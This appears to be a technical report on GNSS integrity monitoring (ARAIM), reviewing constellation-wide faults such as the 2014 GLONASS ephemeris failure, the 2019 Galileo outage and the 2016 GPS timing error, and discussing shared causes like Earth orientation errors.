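In this example, the protection level depends mostly on how accurate the position is without Galileo. The test for a Galileo-wide fault compares the full position with the GPS-only position, so the bound can't be much better than GPS allows. If Galileo were as reliable as GPS, with a 1 in 100 million probability of a constellation-wide fault, that probability would be lower than the risk assigned to the fault, and the receiver could leave out the comparison. Single-satellite faults would then set the protection level. If the standard deviation with any one satellite removed is 1.8 metres, the level would be about 12 metres instead of 25.

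With the default values, the receiver doesn't need to guard against a GPS-wide fault in the way it guards against a Galileo-wide one, so the quality of a Galileo-only position rarely matters. Galileo still makes the normal position more accurate and helps to check individual GPS satellites, but it can't make up for moments when GPS itself is weak.

Blanch and Walter simulated this for horizontal navigation with 23 satellites in each constellation, at points worldwide, every five minutes for a day. In large parts of the world, the protection level did not reliably stay below 556 metres, the limit for a common type of route and approach navigation. It peaked when GPS had poor geometry.

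Blanch and Walter suggest a way to reduce the problem without trusting Galileo more. ARAIM assumes that a Galileo-wide fault can put any error on any satellite, but the most likely kind may be much simpler. If an update to the clock reference reached only some of the satellites, the constellation would split into two groups with different clock offsets. The receiver could estimate the extra offset and still use all the satellites. Fourteen satellites can split into two groups in 8,191 ways, too many for current aircraft receivers to check one by one, so Blanch and Walter derived a single bound that covers all of them.

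In one example, the north–south difference between the full position and a position unaffected by the fault had a standard deviation of 32 metres for an arbitrary Galileo-wide fault. For a split in the clocks, the standard deviation was at most 3.2 metres, and the quick bound on it was 5.9 metres. With the new method, the protection level stayed below 556 metres almost everywhere, assuming that clock splits account for most of the probability of a Galileo-wide fault. If other kinds of Galileo-wide fault are common, the receiver still needs to compare the full position with the GPS-only position.

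Relying on GPS also makes it more dangerous to misstate the size of GPS errors. Lee and colleagues calculated what happens when a satellite's errors are 15% larger than the values in the integrity support message. The risk of misleading guidance rose by at least a fifth of the allowed amount for GPS, but the effect on approaches was negligible for Galileo. When they swapped the two constellations' probabilities of a constellation-wide fault, the results were almost reversed. They also found that a slight overstatement of the errors reduces availability very little, so they favour cautious values.

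### When adding Galileo made the bound worse

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackknife ARAIM* how much depends on the assumed errors. They compared broadcast orbits and clocks from 2020 to 2022 with more precise values calculated afterwards, then used the differences to simulate errors for 24 GPS and 24 Galileo satellites at 288 places, every ten minutes for a day.

Galileo's errors were usually smaller than those of GPS, but its rare large errors were larger. Its errors had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a normal distribution. For example, the errors of one satellite, GSAT0206, had a standard deviation of 28 centimetres, but the largest was 26 metres. ARAIM describes errors with a normal distribution, which needed a standard deviation of 5.3 metres to cover that error. The average standard deviation needed was 5.6 metres for Galileo and 1.7 metres for GPS. The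 receiver therefore treated Galileo satellites as less accurate than GPS satellites, although they were usually more accurate.

Yan and colleagues also tried a bound made from two normal distributions, a narrow one for everyday errors and a wide one for the tails. For GSAT0206, the narrow one had a standard deviation of 24 centimetres and covered about 99% of the errors. The table compares the two models by the value that the receiver's vertical protection level stayed below 99.5% of the time in most places. It also compares them by the share of the Earth where the receiver met the 35-metre limit at least 95% of the time.

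| Error model | Constellations | Vertical protection level | Share of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution (baseline) | GPS | above 50 m | 15% |
| One normal distribution (baseline) | GPS + Galileo | above 60 m | 0% |
| Two normal distributions | GPS | below 45 m | 89% |
| Two normal distributions | GPS + Galileo | below 40 m | 63% |

Adding Galileo increased the protection level with the baseline model. With the better model, it lowered the level at the worst moments, but GPS and Galileo together still met the 35-metre limit in fewer places than GPS alone. Earlier simulations had found that the combination could support LPV-200 worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimistic assumptions about errors in those simulations, such as a standard deviation of 0.96 metres for Galileo.

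GPS and Galileo together probably look worse than GPS alone partly because only the figures for the pair account for constellation-wide faults. The GPS figures leave these faults out because a receiver with GPS alone has nothing to test a GPS-wide fault against. For the pair, the simulation used a fault probability of 1 in 10,000, far above the draft default for GPS. At that value, the receiver must also bound its error with Galileo alone, where the wide distribution has the largest effect.

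The improved model isn't ready for use in flight. The researchers drew the simulated errors from the same three years of data they had used to fit the bounds, so the test doesn't show whether the bounds would hold for future errors. The calculation for two constellations also took a median of 60 seconds on a laptop, while LPV-200 requires an alert within six seconds.

### Where the standards stand in 2026

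In April 2025 ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, announced that its council had adopted technical specifications for ARAIM using two frequencies and several constellations. According to Berz's briefing, the horizontal service is due to start in about 2026 and the vertical service in about 2030. The horizontal service is meant to run on default values, while the United States and the EU are still developing the broadcast messages for GPS and Galileo.

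Aircraft also need certified receivers. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aircraft equipment, is working with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, on a receiver standard that includes horizontal ARAIM for GPS and Galileo. It should appear in June 2027, according to RTCA's June work plan, *Terms of Reference* (2026). The two bodies are considering other additions for a later revision, including vertical ARAIM and BeiDou.

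## What happened when a whole constellation failed?

ARAIM has to allow for constellation-wide faults, and such faults have happened. At 21:00 UTC on 1 April 2014, all the GLONASS satellites began broadcasting wrong ephemerides. Beutler, Dach and colleagues report in *The System*, a column in a satellite navigation magazine, that the resulting satellite positions were wrong by up to 200 kilometres in each of three coordinates. The first two satellites returned to normal after about an hour, and the last at about 07:30 the next morning.

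The pseudoranges and satellite clock corrections remained correct, but receivers calculated their positions from the wrong satellite locations. On the 100-kilometre road, this is like using a map that shows both transmitters five kilometres too far west. The pseudoranges are still 43 and 63 kilometres and the receiver still finds the right clock error, but it puts the car at kilometre 35 instead of 40. Extra transmitters would not reveal the mistake if the map also showed them five kilometres too far west, because the residuals would still be zero.

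The GLONASS fault was nearly a consistent fault, one whose errors agree so well that a consistency test finds nothing wrong. Beutler and colleagues found that each satellite's false positions formed a physically possible orbit, to within about half a metre per coordinate. Together, the false orbits were roughly the true ones rotated by half a degree around one axis through the Earth's centre. That rotation moves a satellite by about 200 kilometres and a GLONASS-only position on the ground by up to about 54 kilometres. The false orbits differed from the rotated true ones by only about 71 metres, so a GLONASS-only receiver would probably have found disagreements of tens of metres while its position was tens of kilometres off.

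*How GLONASS Failed for 11 Hours and Multi-GNSS Survived* (van Diggelen, 2014) shows an error of 50 kilometres for a GLONASS receiver in Harwich, England. Van Diggelen's employer, the chip maker Broadcom, records satellite broadcasts worldwide, and its archive contains no unhealthy flag from any GLONASS satellite during the failure. The Russian monitoring centre's website did list satellites as failed, according to Inside GNSS's *GLONASS Suffers Temporary Systemwide Outage; Multi-GNSS Receiver Overcomes Problem* (2014), but receivers have no access to that site. Beutler and colleagues add that the operator sent no notice through its official channel for users.

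### Two explanations for the slow repair

The head of the Russian space agency, Oleg Ostapenko, later blamed "some mathematical mistakes", which the agency had corrected. Publications from 2014 disagree about why the correction took so long. An earlier edition of GPS World's column *The System* reported that each satellite had to pass over a control station in Russia before operators could reset it.

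Javad Ashjaee, president of the receiver maker JAVAD GNSS, gave a different account after talking to GLONASS engineers. He said an engineer had uploaded the wrong software, and the team needed 11 hours to find and fix the bug before it could send correct data. He also said the operators did not have to wait for satellites to pass over Russia, because GLONASS satellites can relay updates to one another.

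The timing of the repair fits the first explanation better. Beutler, Dach and colleagues (2014) report in *GLONASS and Multi-GNSS in the IGS* that seven satellites were broadcasting correct data again within three hours, which is hard to reconcile with 11 hours of debugging before any correct upload. They also calculated that each satellite was in view of at least one Russian station when it switched back. This is weaker evidence, because Russia is wide enough to have GLONASS satellites in view much of the time.

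### Receivers that coped and receivers that failed

A receiver that used both GPS and GLONASS should have been able to drop GLONASS and continue. Broadcom was testing phones in Seoul during the failure. Van Diggelen reports that a phone using GPS and GLONASS showed positions up to 10 kilometres from its true path. Another phone, with a Broadcom chip that also used BeiDou and QZSS, Japan's regional system, tracked its path correctly. According to Inside GNSS, that phone's software removed the bad GLONASS data every time.

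According to Van Diggelen, a receiver with three independent systems can easily identify the one that has failed. The phone with two systems had the two-source problem described in the previous section. Its GPS satellites agreed with one another and its GLONASS satellites nearly did, but the two groups disagreed by kilometres. The other phone also used BeiDou, a third group, which agreed with GPS.

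The test doesn't show how much of the difference was due to BeiDou, because the phones had chips and software from different manufacturers, one of them Broadcom. Better software on the phone with two systems might have used clues such as a sudden jump of kilometres in its position. In 2014 BeiDou served mainly Asia and the Pacific, so phones elsewhere could not yet rely on it in the same way. Van Diggelen expected Galileo to make this protection available worldwide.

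Some receivers also stopped tracking GPS, which was working normally. In a network of about 60 receivers in Switzerland and neighbouring countries, about 40% lost both constellations, and staff had to reset them by hand the next morning. Beutler and colleagues explain that some receivers use the broadcast GLONASS orbits to help them track the satellites. Receivers that don't use these orbits kept working normally. Among those that do, the best removed GLONASS and continued with fewer satellites, while the worst stopped tracking everything.

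UNAVCO, an American research organisation that archives data from navigation stations, found similar problems on a larger scale. Berglund, Blume and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of the April 1st, 2014 GLONASS Outage on GNSS Receivers*, examined 316 stations that were tracking GLONASS at the time. Of these, 131 (41%) had trouble with GLONASS and 67 (21%) with GPS.

In New Zealand, most of the 79 GLONASS-capable receivers in the GeoNet network stopped tracking completely. When the operators switched off GLONASS on some of them, those receivers immediately went back to normal. This is good evidence that the receivers' handling of GLONASS data caused the failure, since GPS signals were available throughout. Blume, Berglund and colleagues (2014) conclude in an abstract that using several constellations "hindered rather than helped during this outage".

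Berglund and colleagues think the main cause was probably a failure of RAIM, which should have excluded the bad ephemerides. They don't say how it failed, but one possible explanation is that classical RAIM assumes only one satellite is faulty. If six GLONASS satellites are wrong and the software leaves out one satellite at a time, at least five wrong ones always remain. The software therefore never finds a set that agrees, even though the GPS satellites alone would agree.

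The fault also affected the receivers' clocks. On one Javad receiver, the function that keeps the clock aligned malfunctioned until a reboot the next day. Most stations that used a better external clock tracked both constellations normally.

The effect of using different types of receiver is less clear. In *GLONASS Navigation message failure impact on IGS* (2014), Romero, who chaired the infrastructure committee of the International GNSS Service (IGS), a worldwide network of scientific stations, credits the network's stability to its mix of equipment. The failure badly affected Switzerland's AGNES network, which used a single receiver type. This fits Romero's view, but Blume and colleagues found no factor common to the receivers that failed. A poster by Berglund and colleagues, based on the same data, says that receiver type seemed to matter.

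### Why scientists barely noticed

On 3 April, a member of the IGS governing board emailed colleagues to ask what they knew about the failure. An analyst at ESA replied, in essence, that normal processing had continued and nobody had noticed.

The IGS combines data from more than 200 agencies to calculate precise orbits. Its analysis centres don't need the broadcast ephemerides, because they can predict each satellite's path from its precise orbits for the preceding days. The raw measurements were still good, and the centres lost only about 10% of their usual GLONASS observations on 2 April. The failure also covered only three hours of one calendar day and seven of the next. Beutler and colleagues warn that a failure lasting more than a day would have done more harm.

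The same predictions could have exposed the fault while it was happening. Broadcom also predicts satellite orbits, and when it later compared its predictions with the recorded broadcasts, it found position errors of more than 100 kilometres and no clock error. A receiver that stores such a prediction can check each ephemeris without another constellation, but the prediction must come from a separate calculation, or it could contain the same mistake.

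The IGS was not fully protected. Its real-time service sends users corrections to the broadcast orbits, so Beutler and colleagues call the broadcasts a "single point of failure". They suggest either checking every constellation's broadcasts in real time or reconsidering their use in the service. They also recommend calculating positions from GPS and GLONASS separately before combining them, which makes a problem in one constellation easier to spot, and they want receiver software to do the same.

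GLONASS failed again on 14 April 2014, but this time the satellites broadcast a warning. Eight of them switched their status to unhealthy at once for about half an hour, and most receivers would have ignored them. According to GPS World, some places may have had too few satellites left to calculate a position from GLONASS alone. A receiver that also used GPS had fewer satellites to work with, but no false data to detect.

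### How Galileo stopped updating its orbits

Galileo's longest outage began during an upgrade of its ground segment. In ESA's *Lessons Learned from the Galileo programme*, the agency explains that engineers were upgrading the control centres one after the other in July 2019, which temporarily reduced their redundancy. On 10 July, three things went wrong in quick succession:

- someone mishandled temporary equipment installed for the upgrade
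- equipment needed to establish Galileo's reference time developed a fault
- that equipment was not in its normal configuration

At 00:50 UTC on 11 July, the ground segment lost the ability to generate navigation messages. ESA says that one or two of these failures alone would not have interrupted the service.

Galileo has control centres at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany. The malfunction affected equipment at both, according to *European Galileo satellite navigation system resumes Initial Services* (2019) from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which hosts the German site. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted by Gutierrez in *Brussels View*, said that "the standard redundancy between the centres was not available" during the upgrade. ESA calls the three events independent, but at least the mishandling would not have happened without the upgrade, which had also weakened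 the backup.

The operators tried switching to redundant facilities, but this did not work, so they had to analyse the system's logs to understand the failure. By the time they did, a quick restart was no longer possible, and the system needed time to calculate accurate orbits and clocks again. ESA says the restart was also deliberately slow to protect the quality of the service.

The Commission set up an independent inquiry, whose published recommendations cover operations, resilience, training and communication with users. According to de Selding, in *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper installation of equipment'*, the inquiry blamed the mishandled temporary equipment and a defective installation. Only a summary is public. Spaceopal's *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) says the Commission kept the detailed analysis of the causes to itself. Spaceopal,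 which operates Galileo, also says the inquiry found it not responsible, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

Other accounts are less certain. Hansens, in *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*, cites an unpublished document that makes ten recommendations and criticises an unclear chain of command between the Commission, ESA and the EU agency that provided the service. In *The July Galileo Outage*, the software developer Bert Hubert reconstructs the events using conference slides. Hubert suggests that the orbits and clocks had drifted so far from their last known state that the operators had to start the calculation almost from scratch, and that a working backup site would probably have provided a better starting point. This fits ESA's description of a long restart, but it is an outsider's interpretation.

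Galileo had already had a failure in November 2018 that its backup could not prevent. After a reboot, a clock in one of the ground segment's timing facilities set itself to a date in 1994. The operators switched to the redundant facility, which made the same error because it had the same bug. ESA traced the error to an integer overflow in a calculation used to set clocks over a network. An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space a program gives it. The outage lasted only a few hours.

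### Old orbits and the four-hour limit

During the 2019 outage, the Galileo satellites kept transmitting, but their orbit and clock data became outdated. The European GNSS Agency told users in *Galileo Initial Service recovery actions underway* that receivers using several constellations would continue with the others, while Galileo-only receivers would have no position. *Analysis of the Signal Outage* (Dovis, Minetto and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this for several devices in Turin. A commercial u-blox receiver set to use only Galileo reported no position, and three phones treated the Galileo satellites as unusable.

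The combined positions with errors of 500 metres or more, mentioned earlier, came from the same team's research receiver. Galileo's rules forbid using navigation data beyond its broadcast period, normally four hours at most. The researchers had bypassed this check in their own software, so the receiver kept using the old orbits. The same signals therefore caused an outage on the u-blox receiver but gave the research receiver misleading data. When the team replaced the old orbits with IGS data, the positions were acceptable again.

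The receivers also recovered unevenly. On 17 July, when fresh orbits were available, the satellites' accuracy flag changed to a value meaning that there was no accuracy prediction. The u-blox receiver started using Galileo again, but one of the phones continued to exclude it. Receivers with identical data can therefore treat the same warning differently.

Warnings to people took longer than the four-hour limit. According to the European GNSS Agency's *Galileo Initial Services have now been restored* (2019), the first notice of possible degradation appeared at 14:45 on 11 July, about 14 hours after message generation failed. The notice of a full outage followed on 13 July.

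The damage shows up mainly in Galileo's availability figures. *Galileo performance assessment*, by EUSPA, the EU agency that now runs the service, reports that Galileo met its positioning target 81% of the time in July 2019 and well over 99% of the time in the next two months. The committed level was only 77%, so July met the commitment despite a week without service. Over the whole third quarter, the ranging error stayed below 0.5 metres for 95% of the time that satellites counted as healthy. That figure excludes signals whose data had passed the age limit, so it doesn't show what happened to a receiver that ignored the limit.

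Scientific users again had few problems. Beutler (2019), in *Galileo and its Outage in July 2019 from the IGS-MGEX Perspective*, found no loss of quality in the IGS's Galileo orbits and clocks. Unlike the GLONASS failure, the outage did not disrupt receivers' tracking. A receiver can tell from a timestamp that ephemerides are out of date, as Galileo's were, but the GLONASS ephemerides were new, so a receiver needed some other source to show that they were wrong.

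### The GPS timing error of January 2016

Old data also caused the 13-microsecond error in the UTC offset that GPS satellites broadcast in January 2016. The US Air Force, in a statement reprinted in RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016), traced the error to a ground software problem that appeared when operators removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation.

The bad data spread gradually because operators normally upload to each satellite about once a day. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that it took about eight hours to reach all the affected satellites. The operators learned of the problem from users. They then stopped all uploads, found the cause and sent out correct data. The last satellite was back to normal almost 14 hours after the first bad broadcast.

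Receivers had enough information to avoid the error. The faulty values carried a reference date of 11 May 2014, although such data are normally valid for only six days. Every user also had at least one satellite in view broadcasting correct values. Many receivers rejected the old data, while others used them and gave the wrong time.

Kovach and colleagues suggest a simple rule for choosing among the available values. A receiver should accept values only from a healthy satellite, and only if their reference time is between the present and 72 hours ahead. If several sets qualify, it should use the one with the latest reference time. When they applied this rule to the week of the fault, the error stayed within two nanoseconds. They acknowledge that the rule would not catch wrong values with a plausible reference time.

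## What do the constellations share that could make them fail together?

The false GLONASS orbits of April 2014 nearly agreed with one another, so a GLONASS-only receiver could have detected the fault only from the small disagreement between them. If the errors had agreed exactly, the receiver would have detected nothing. *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting Constellation-wide Faults* (Lee, 2013) proves this in a few lines.

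### Why a consistent fault is invisible

In the road example, the map showed both transmitters five kilometres too far west, which put the car at kilometre 35 instead of 40, with residuals of zero. Wrong pseudoranges can have the same effect. If the pseudorange from the western transmitter is five kilometres too short and the one from the eastern transmitter is five kilometres too long, they match what a car at kilometre 35 would measure from two healthy transmitters.

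The general proof starts from the equation y = Gx + n, where x holds the position and clock error. A fault adds a set of errors f to the measurements, so y = Gx + f + n. If the receiver really moved by some amount d, its pseudoranges would change by Gd. When the fault's errors happen to equal such a change, f = Gd, and the equation becomes:

y = Gx + Gd + n = G(x + d) + n

This is also the equation of a receiver at x + d with no fault, so least squares returns x + d, and the residuals are those that noise alone would produce. The chi-square sum doesn't rise, however large d is. Leaving out satellites doesn't help, because the errors of the remaining ones still match the same shift. Every position in a solution separation test is wrong by d, so the differences between them look normal.

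Lee also shows that any constellation-wide error splits into two parts. One part matches a shift of the receiver and goes into the computed position, and the other matches no shift and goes into the residuals. In the GLONASS failure, the first part reached about 54 kilometres, while the second was only tens of metres. Some constellation-wide faults leave much more in the residuals. When Lee simulated a control centre using a wrong value for the strength of the Earth's gravity, a receiver could detect the fault well enough for landing approaches almost everywhere.

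A station at a known position can detect a consistent fault immediately. If a car is parked at a surveyed mark at kilometre 40 and its receiver shows 35, something is wrong. Ground monitor stations work this way, but a moving receiver can't, because its true position is unknown.

### A wrong value for the Earth's rotation

The best-known way to produce a consistent fault involves the Earth orientation parameters. Control centres calculate orbits in coordinates fixed relative to distant stars, because a satellite's motion is simplest to describe there, but receivers need the satellite's position relative to the rotating Earth. The Earth orientation parameters are the three numbers used to convert between the two. Two give the point where the Earth's rotation axis meets the surface, and the third gives the difference between UTC and the time measured by the Earth's rotation.

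If the rotation angle is wrong, every converted orbit turns about the Earth's axis by the same amount. A receiver's computed position is then too far east or west by that angle. Because the satellites and the receiver turn together, the distances between them still match the true distances, and the residuals don't change. According to Perea (2014), a wrong rotation angle is the only constellation-wide fault that the GPS performance standard lists.

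Something similar happened to one GPS satellite on 17 June 2012. The FAA's *PRN 19 Ephemeris Update Anomaly on 17 June 2012* (2012), a report by the US aviation regulator, describes how the satellite, PRN 19, broadcast a bad ephemeris for 26.5 minutes, starting at 00:10:48 GPS time. It broadcast a healthy status throughout, with a stated accuracy of 2.4 metres. The clock data and the north–south coordinate were correct. The orbit data listed in the report differ from the correct ones almost entirely by a turn of about 0.0000729 radians around the Earth's axis, the angle the Earth rotates in one second. This put the satellite's broadcast position off by nearly two kilometres.

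The FAA gives no cause. The *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) by EU-U.S. Working Group C, which developed ARAIM, calls the event an Earth orientation fault. A program may have applied a leap second too early. One was due at the end of that month, and applying it early would have turned the orbit by about this much.

Only one satellite was wrong, so this was an ordinary fault for RAIM. The FAA ran recordings from Gander in Newfoundland through two versions of the test. The newer version excluded the satellite for the whole event, and the horizontal error never exceeded 3.1 metres. The older version excluded it at first but readmitted it for the last seven minutes, when the error reached 35.5 metres. That version tolerates larger disagreements because it still allows for the deliberate errors that the United States added to civil GPS signals until 2000. WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS, has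 its own ground stations and blocked the bad data. GPS users did not receive an official notice until the following evening.

If all the GPS satellites had broadcast the same error, receivers on the equator would have been wrong by about 465 metres, and those at 50 degrees north by about 300. A receiver using only GPS could not have detected the error.

### Why the error usually cancels

Most errors in these parameters do far less harm. Walter and colleagues explain that a control centre uses the parameters twice, first to convert its stations' measurements into star-fixed coordinates and later to convert the predicted orbits back. A constant error in the rotation angle therefore cancels out. Han (2021) gives the same explanation for BeiDou, whose orbit calculations cover only a few days at a time. Han adds that the parameters matter much more if the satellites have to work without the control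 centre, since they may then depend on long-term forecasts.

The value can cause a large error only if it changes between the two conversions or its error tilts the axis. A one-second jump between them would produce an error like the one in June 2012. Natural events are unlikely to cause such a jump. The EU–US group reports that, according to NASA's models, recent major earthquakes changed the length of the day by less than ten microseconds, which would move positions by less than five millimetres a day. The group therefore concentrates on wrong values that the control centre fails to catch before an upload.

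Small consistent errors occur all the time. *Study on systematic errors of BDS-3 broadcast ephemeris* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three years of orbits broadcast by the newest BeiDou generation with precise orbits calculated afterwards. The broadcast orbits rotated together relative to the precise ones, with a correlation of up to 0.99 between the three orbital planes. Correcting for this shared rotation cut the typical error along the satellites' path from 29 to 12.5 centimetres. The errors also grew during each week, which fits a weekly update of the Earth orientation parameters.

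Those turns were mostly within five milliarcseconds. One milliarcsecond is a 3,600,000th of a degree and moves a point on the Earth's surface by about three centimetres, so the turns usually shifted positions by less than 20 centimetres, which is harmless for most users. But the usual measure of satellite quality, the average ranging error, changed by only about a centimetre when the researchers corrected the turn. That measure gives little weight to sideways orbit errors, so a much larger turn could also change it only slightly.

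### What a second constellation reveals

Suppose the road has a GPS and a Galileo transmitter at each end, and the map shows both GPS transmitters five kilometres too far west. The GPS pair alone puts the car at kilometre 35, and the Galileo pair alone puts it at kilometre 40. A least-squares fit to all four gives 37.5, with a residual of 2.5 kilometres on every transmitter, so the fault is now obvious, though it could not be detected from the GPS pair alone. But if the Galileo map contains the same five-kilometre error, both pairs put the car at kilometre 35 and every residual is zero.

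Lee's method depends on that condition because it assumes that a fault affects only one constellation at a time. It also uses the fact that an Earth orientation fault moves a position sideways but hardly changes its height, so the suspect satellites can still help determine the height. Blanch and Walter similarly note that knowing a fault's direction leaves the receiver with a much stronger position to compare against.

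Lee simulated ten days of landing approaches with 21 GPS satellites and 24 or 21 Galileo satellites. The table shows the percentage of the Earth between 70 degrees north and south where LPV-200 was available at least 99.5% of the time.

| Consistent fault to guard against | 24 Galileo satellites | 21 Galileo satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift only (Earth orientation) | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical shift no larger than the sideways one | 96 | 74 |
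| Any shift | 62 | 39 |

A receiver can approve an approach less often when it assumes less about the fault, and standard ARAIM assumes nothing about the shape of a constellation-wide fault. Lee also assumed satellite errors with a standard deviation of half a metre, well below the draft default values, so the real percentages would probably be lower.

A receiver that detects the disagreement still has to determine which constellation is wrong. Under the default probabilities from the integrity support message, a Galileo-wide fault is 20,000 times as likely as a GPS-wide one. If GPS had the Earth orientation fault, the receiver would probably discard Galileo and continue with GPS measurements that are perfectly consistent with each other but give a false position. A third constellation could reverse that choice, as BeiDou may have done for the phone in Seoul.

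Comparing new orbits with stored ones could also reveal the fault, as it could have for GLONASS in 2014. The EU–US group suggests checking each new ephemeris against the last validated one. In June 2012, this check would have shown the satellite jumping by nearly two kilometres. It works the same way if every constellation takes in the same wrong value.

### Where the operators get their values

Walter and colleagues list what all four constellations have in common. They use the same physical constants, which don't change, and a receiver can ignore or estimate the differences between their coordinate frames and clocks. That leaves predictions of the Earth's orientation as the only potential source of a common error between constellations, in their view. Each operator has its own supplier:

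- **GPS:** the US Naval Observatory produces the values, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency downloads them, and the GPS operator receives them from the agency
- **GLONASS:** Russia's Institute of Applied Astronomy
- **Galileo:** the Paris Observatory and other European observatories
- **BeiDou:** China's national observatories

These suppliers are less separate than the list suggests, because the American and European ones both belong to the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS), which coordinates the estimates worldwide. Its centre for rapid results and predictions is at the US Naval Observatory, and its Earth Orientation Center is at the Paris Observatory, according to NASA's *IERS Rapid Service/Prediction Center for Earth Orientation Parameters*. Walter and colleagues say that the Russian institute also takes part in the estimation.

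The rapid service publishes its values in Bulletin A. According to ESA's *Earth Rotation Parameter Products*, the agency still relies on the IERS to combine measurements and make long-term predictions. ESA considers this dependence on a single source outside Europe a risk to its missions and to EU programmes, and it has started to publish its own values. A conference abstract, *Status of ESA's independent Earth Orientation Parameter products*, adds that ESA had repeatedly received outdated predictions or none at all. Those were mostly supply failures, which a user can notice. NASA's backup copy of the bulletin helps when data is missing, but it would also contain any wrong value in the original.

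The measurements behind the bulletin overlap too. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *IERS Rapid Service / Prediction Center*, IGS results dominate the estimate of the pole's position, so satellite navigation helps produce the numbers it uses. This loop is less dangerous because the IGS calculates its own orbits and didn't inherit the false GLONASS broadcasts in 2014. Satellites alone can't determine the rotation angle. That requires VLBI, a technique in which radio telescopes observe distant objects in the sky, so VLBI errors could reach several suppliers.

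The rapid service guards against such errors by using several measurement techniques, different station networks, and contributors who use different analysis software (Byram 2024, *The IERS Rapid Service Prediction Center Mission, Challenges, and Developments*). A person also reviews and approves each day's solution. Galileo has a further check because a European facility computes its own Earth orientation values and orbits, as described in ESA's *Galileo Geodetic Service Provider (GGSP)*. Its rapid results arrive with a 12-hour delay, too late to stop a bad upload but soon enough to expose a persistent error.

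Walter and colleagues conclude that the chance of harmful, consistent errors on several constellations at once is negligible. The true values change by at most about 25 centimetres a day at the Earth's surface, so a control centre can easily notice a jump of a metre or more. An error would also have to get past several centres and operators. Since operators don't update all satellites at the same time, receivers would detect a disagreement while the error was spreading.

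The June 2012 event supports the last argument and weakens the first. An error equivalent to 465 metres on the ground got past the GPS operator's checks and reached a satellite, though a one-metre screen should have stopped it. It lasted less than half an hour and affected no other satellite. If the mistake arose inside the GPS control software, no other operator could have received it, but the FAA report doesn't establish whether it arose there. The organisations don't publish the details of their checks. Nobody has documented a case in which two constellations took in the same wrong value.

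### The arithmetic of one shared cause

Even a very unlikely shared cause can outweigh everything else. The chance that GPS and Galileo are both wrong has two parts:

chance that both are wrong ≈ chance of a shared cause + (chance of a GPS-wide fault × chance of a Galileo-wide fault)

With the default values, the second part is still 2 in a trillion, or one hour in 57 million years. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared cause makes both constellations wrong with a probability of 1 in 10 million, or one hour in about 1,100 years. That is 50,000 times as likely as both being wrong by coincidence, so the total is almost exactly 1 in 10 million.

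More reliable constellations would hardly change this total. Making Galileo-wide faults a hundred times rarer would reduce the second part to 2 in 100 trillion but leave the total at 1 in 10 million. A third constellation would help only if the shared cause didn't affect it too.

The illustrative value is also large enough to matter for landing approaches, because this one cause would exceed the joint group's whole allowance of 8 in 100 million for untested fault combinations. A receiver that multiplies the two default probabilities leaves this shared cause out of its calculation.

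Operating records can't show that a shared cause is as rare as the product. Walter and colleagues estimate a fault rate by adding half a fault to the number observed and dividing by the observation time. Ten years without a joint failure would give a rate of about 6 in a million per hour. If each failure lasted an hour, the probability of a joint failure at any moment would be about 6 in a million, which is 60 times the illustrative value and three million times the product. Confidence in a smaller probability has to come from knowing how the systems work and what they share.

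### Satellites that navigate by other satellites

Low-orbit satellites could be used to check GPS, but their design can make them depend on it. Companies have launched thousands of them for communications, and their signals could also help with positioning. They cross the sky in minutes, so a receiver quickly gets measurements from many directions. The cheapest way for such a satellite to find its own orbit is to carry a GPS and Galileo receiver, but then an error in GPS can spread to the satellites that were supposed to check it.

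*Impact of Cascading Faults on Mega-Constellation-Augmented GNSS PPP Integrity* (Racelis and Joerger, 2020) simulates how GPS and Galileo faults could spread to low-orbit satellites that rely on them. The simulation combined 27 GPS and 27 Galileo satellites with 1,584 low-orbit satellites modelled on the first part of SpaceX's Starlink. Each low-orbit satellite calculated its position from GPS and Galileo and sent it to ground stations, which produced the ephemerides for users. The simulation assumed the worst case, in which any GPS or Galileo fault that the low-orbit satellites' receivers missed caused a fault in every low-orbit satellite in view.

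The requirement, taken from automated driving, set alert limits of 1.5 metres horizontally and 2.5 metres vertically and a maximum risk of one in a million per hour. The table shows how often the system met it over a day in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Satellites used | Share of GPS and Galileo faults missed on board | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPS + Galileo | – | 81.1% |
| With low-orbit satellites | all | 34.6% |
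| With low-orbit satellites | 1 in 10 | 86.0% |
| With low-orbit satellites | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

Adding 1,584 low-orbit satellites without an onboard check more than halved availability. Without the check, a GPS or Galileo fault removed the low-orbit satellites as well, leaving the receiver few measurements to fall back on. The new satellites also brought faults of their own, and the receiver had to divide its allowance for false alarms among more tests. Even a check that missed one fault in ten made the addition worthwhile. With the best check, the share of locations worldwide where the system was available at least 95% of the time rose from 34% to 82%.

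These are simulated results, and several assumptions favour the combination. Racelis and Joerger gave Galileo-wide faults a probability of 1 in 100 million, while the current draft defaults use 2 in 10,000. They also ignored ordinary errors that a low-orbit satellite and a user on the ground might share through GPS, and their error models for low-orbit signals still needed testing against real data. But they also assumed that every missed fault spreads to all satellites in view, which may make the result look worse than it should. The dependence disappears only if operators track the low-orbit satellites without GPS or Galileo, for example with measurements from the ground.

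### The ionosphere and solar storms

Signals from all four constellations pass through the same ionosphere, which delays them. If a receiver corrects the delay badly, the error in its measured distances is smallest for satellites overhead and grows towards the horizon. Much of that pattern looks like a change in the receiver's height and clock error, so checking whether the measurements agree with each other misses that part of the error. A second constellation doesn't expose it either, because its signals are delayed in the same way.

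Measuring on two frequencies removes most of the ionospheric delay, but it doesn't help when the ionosphere becomes so uneven that the receiver loses the signals. If the receiver loses only one frequency, it can continue with the other at a lower standard. The EU–US group estimated that with 24 GPS and 24 Galileo satellites, ARAIM could support routes that keep an aircraft within 0.1 nautical miles of its path using both frequencies, or within 0.3 using the L5 signal alone.

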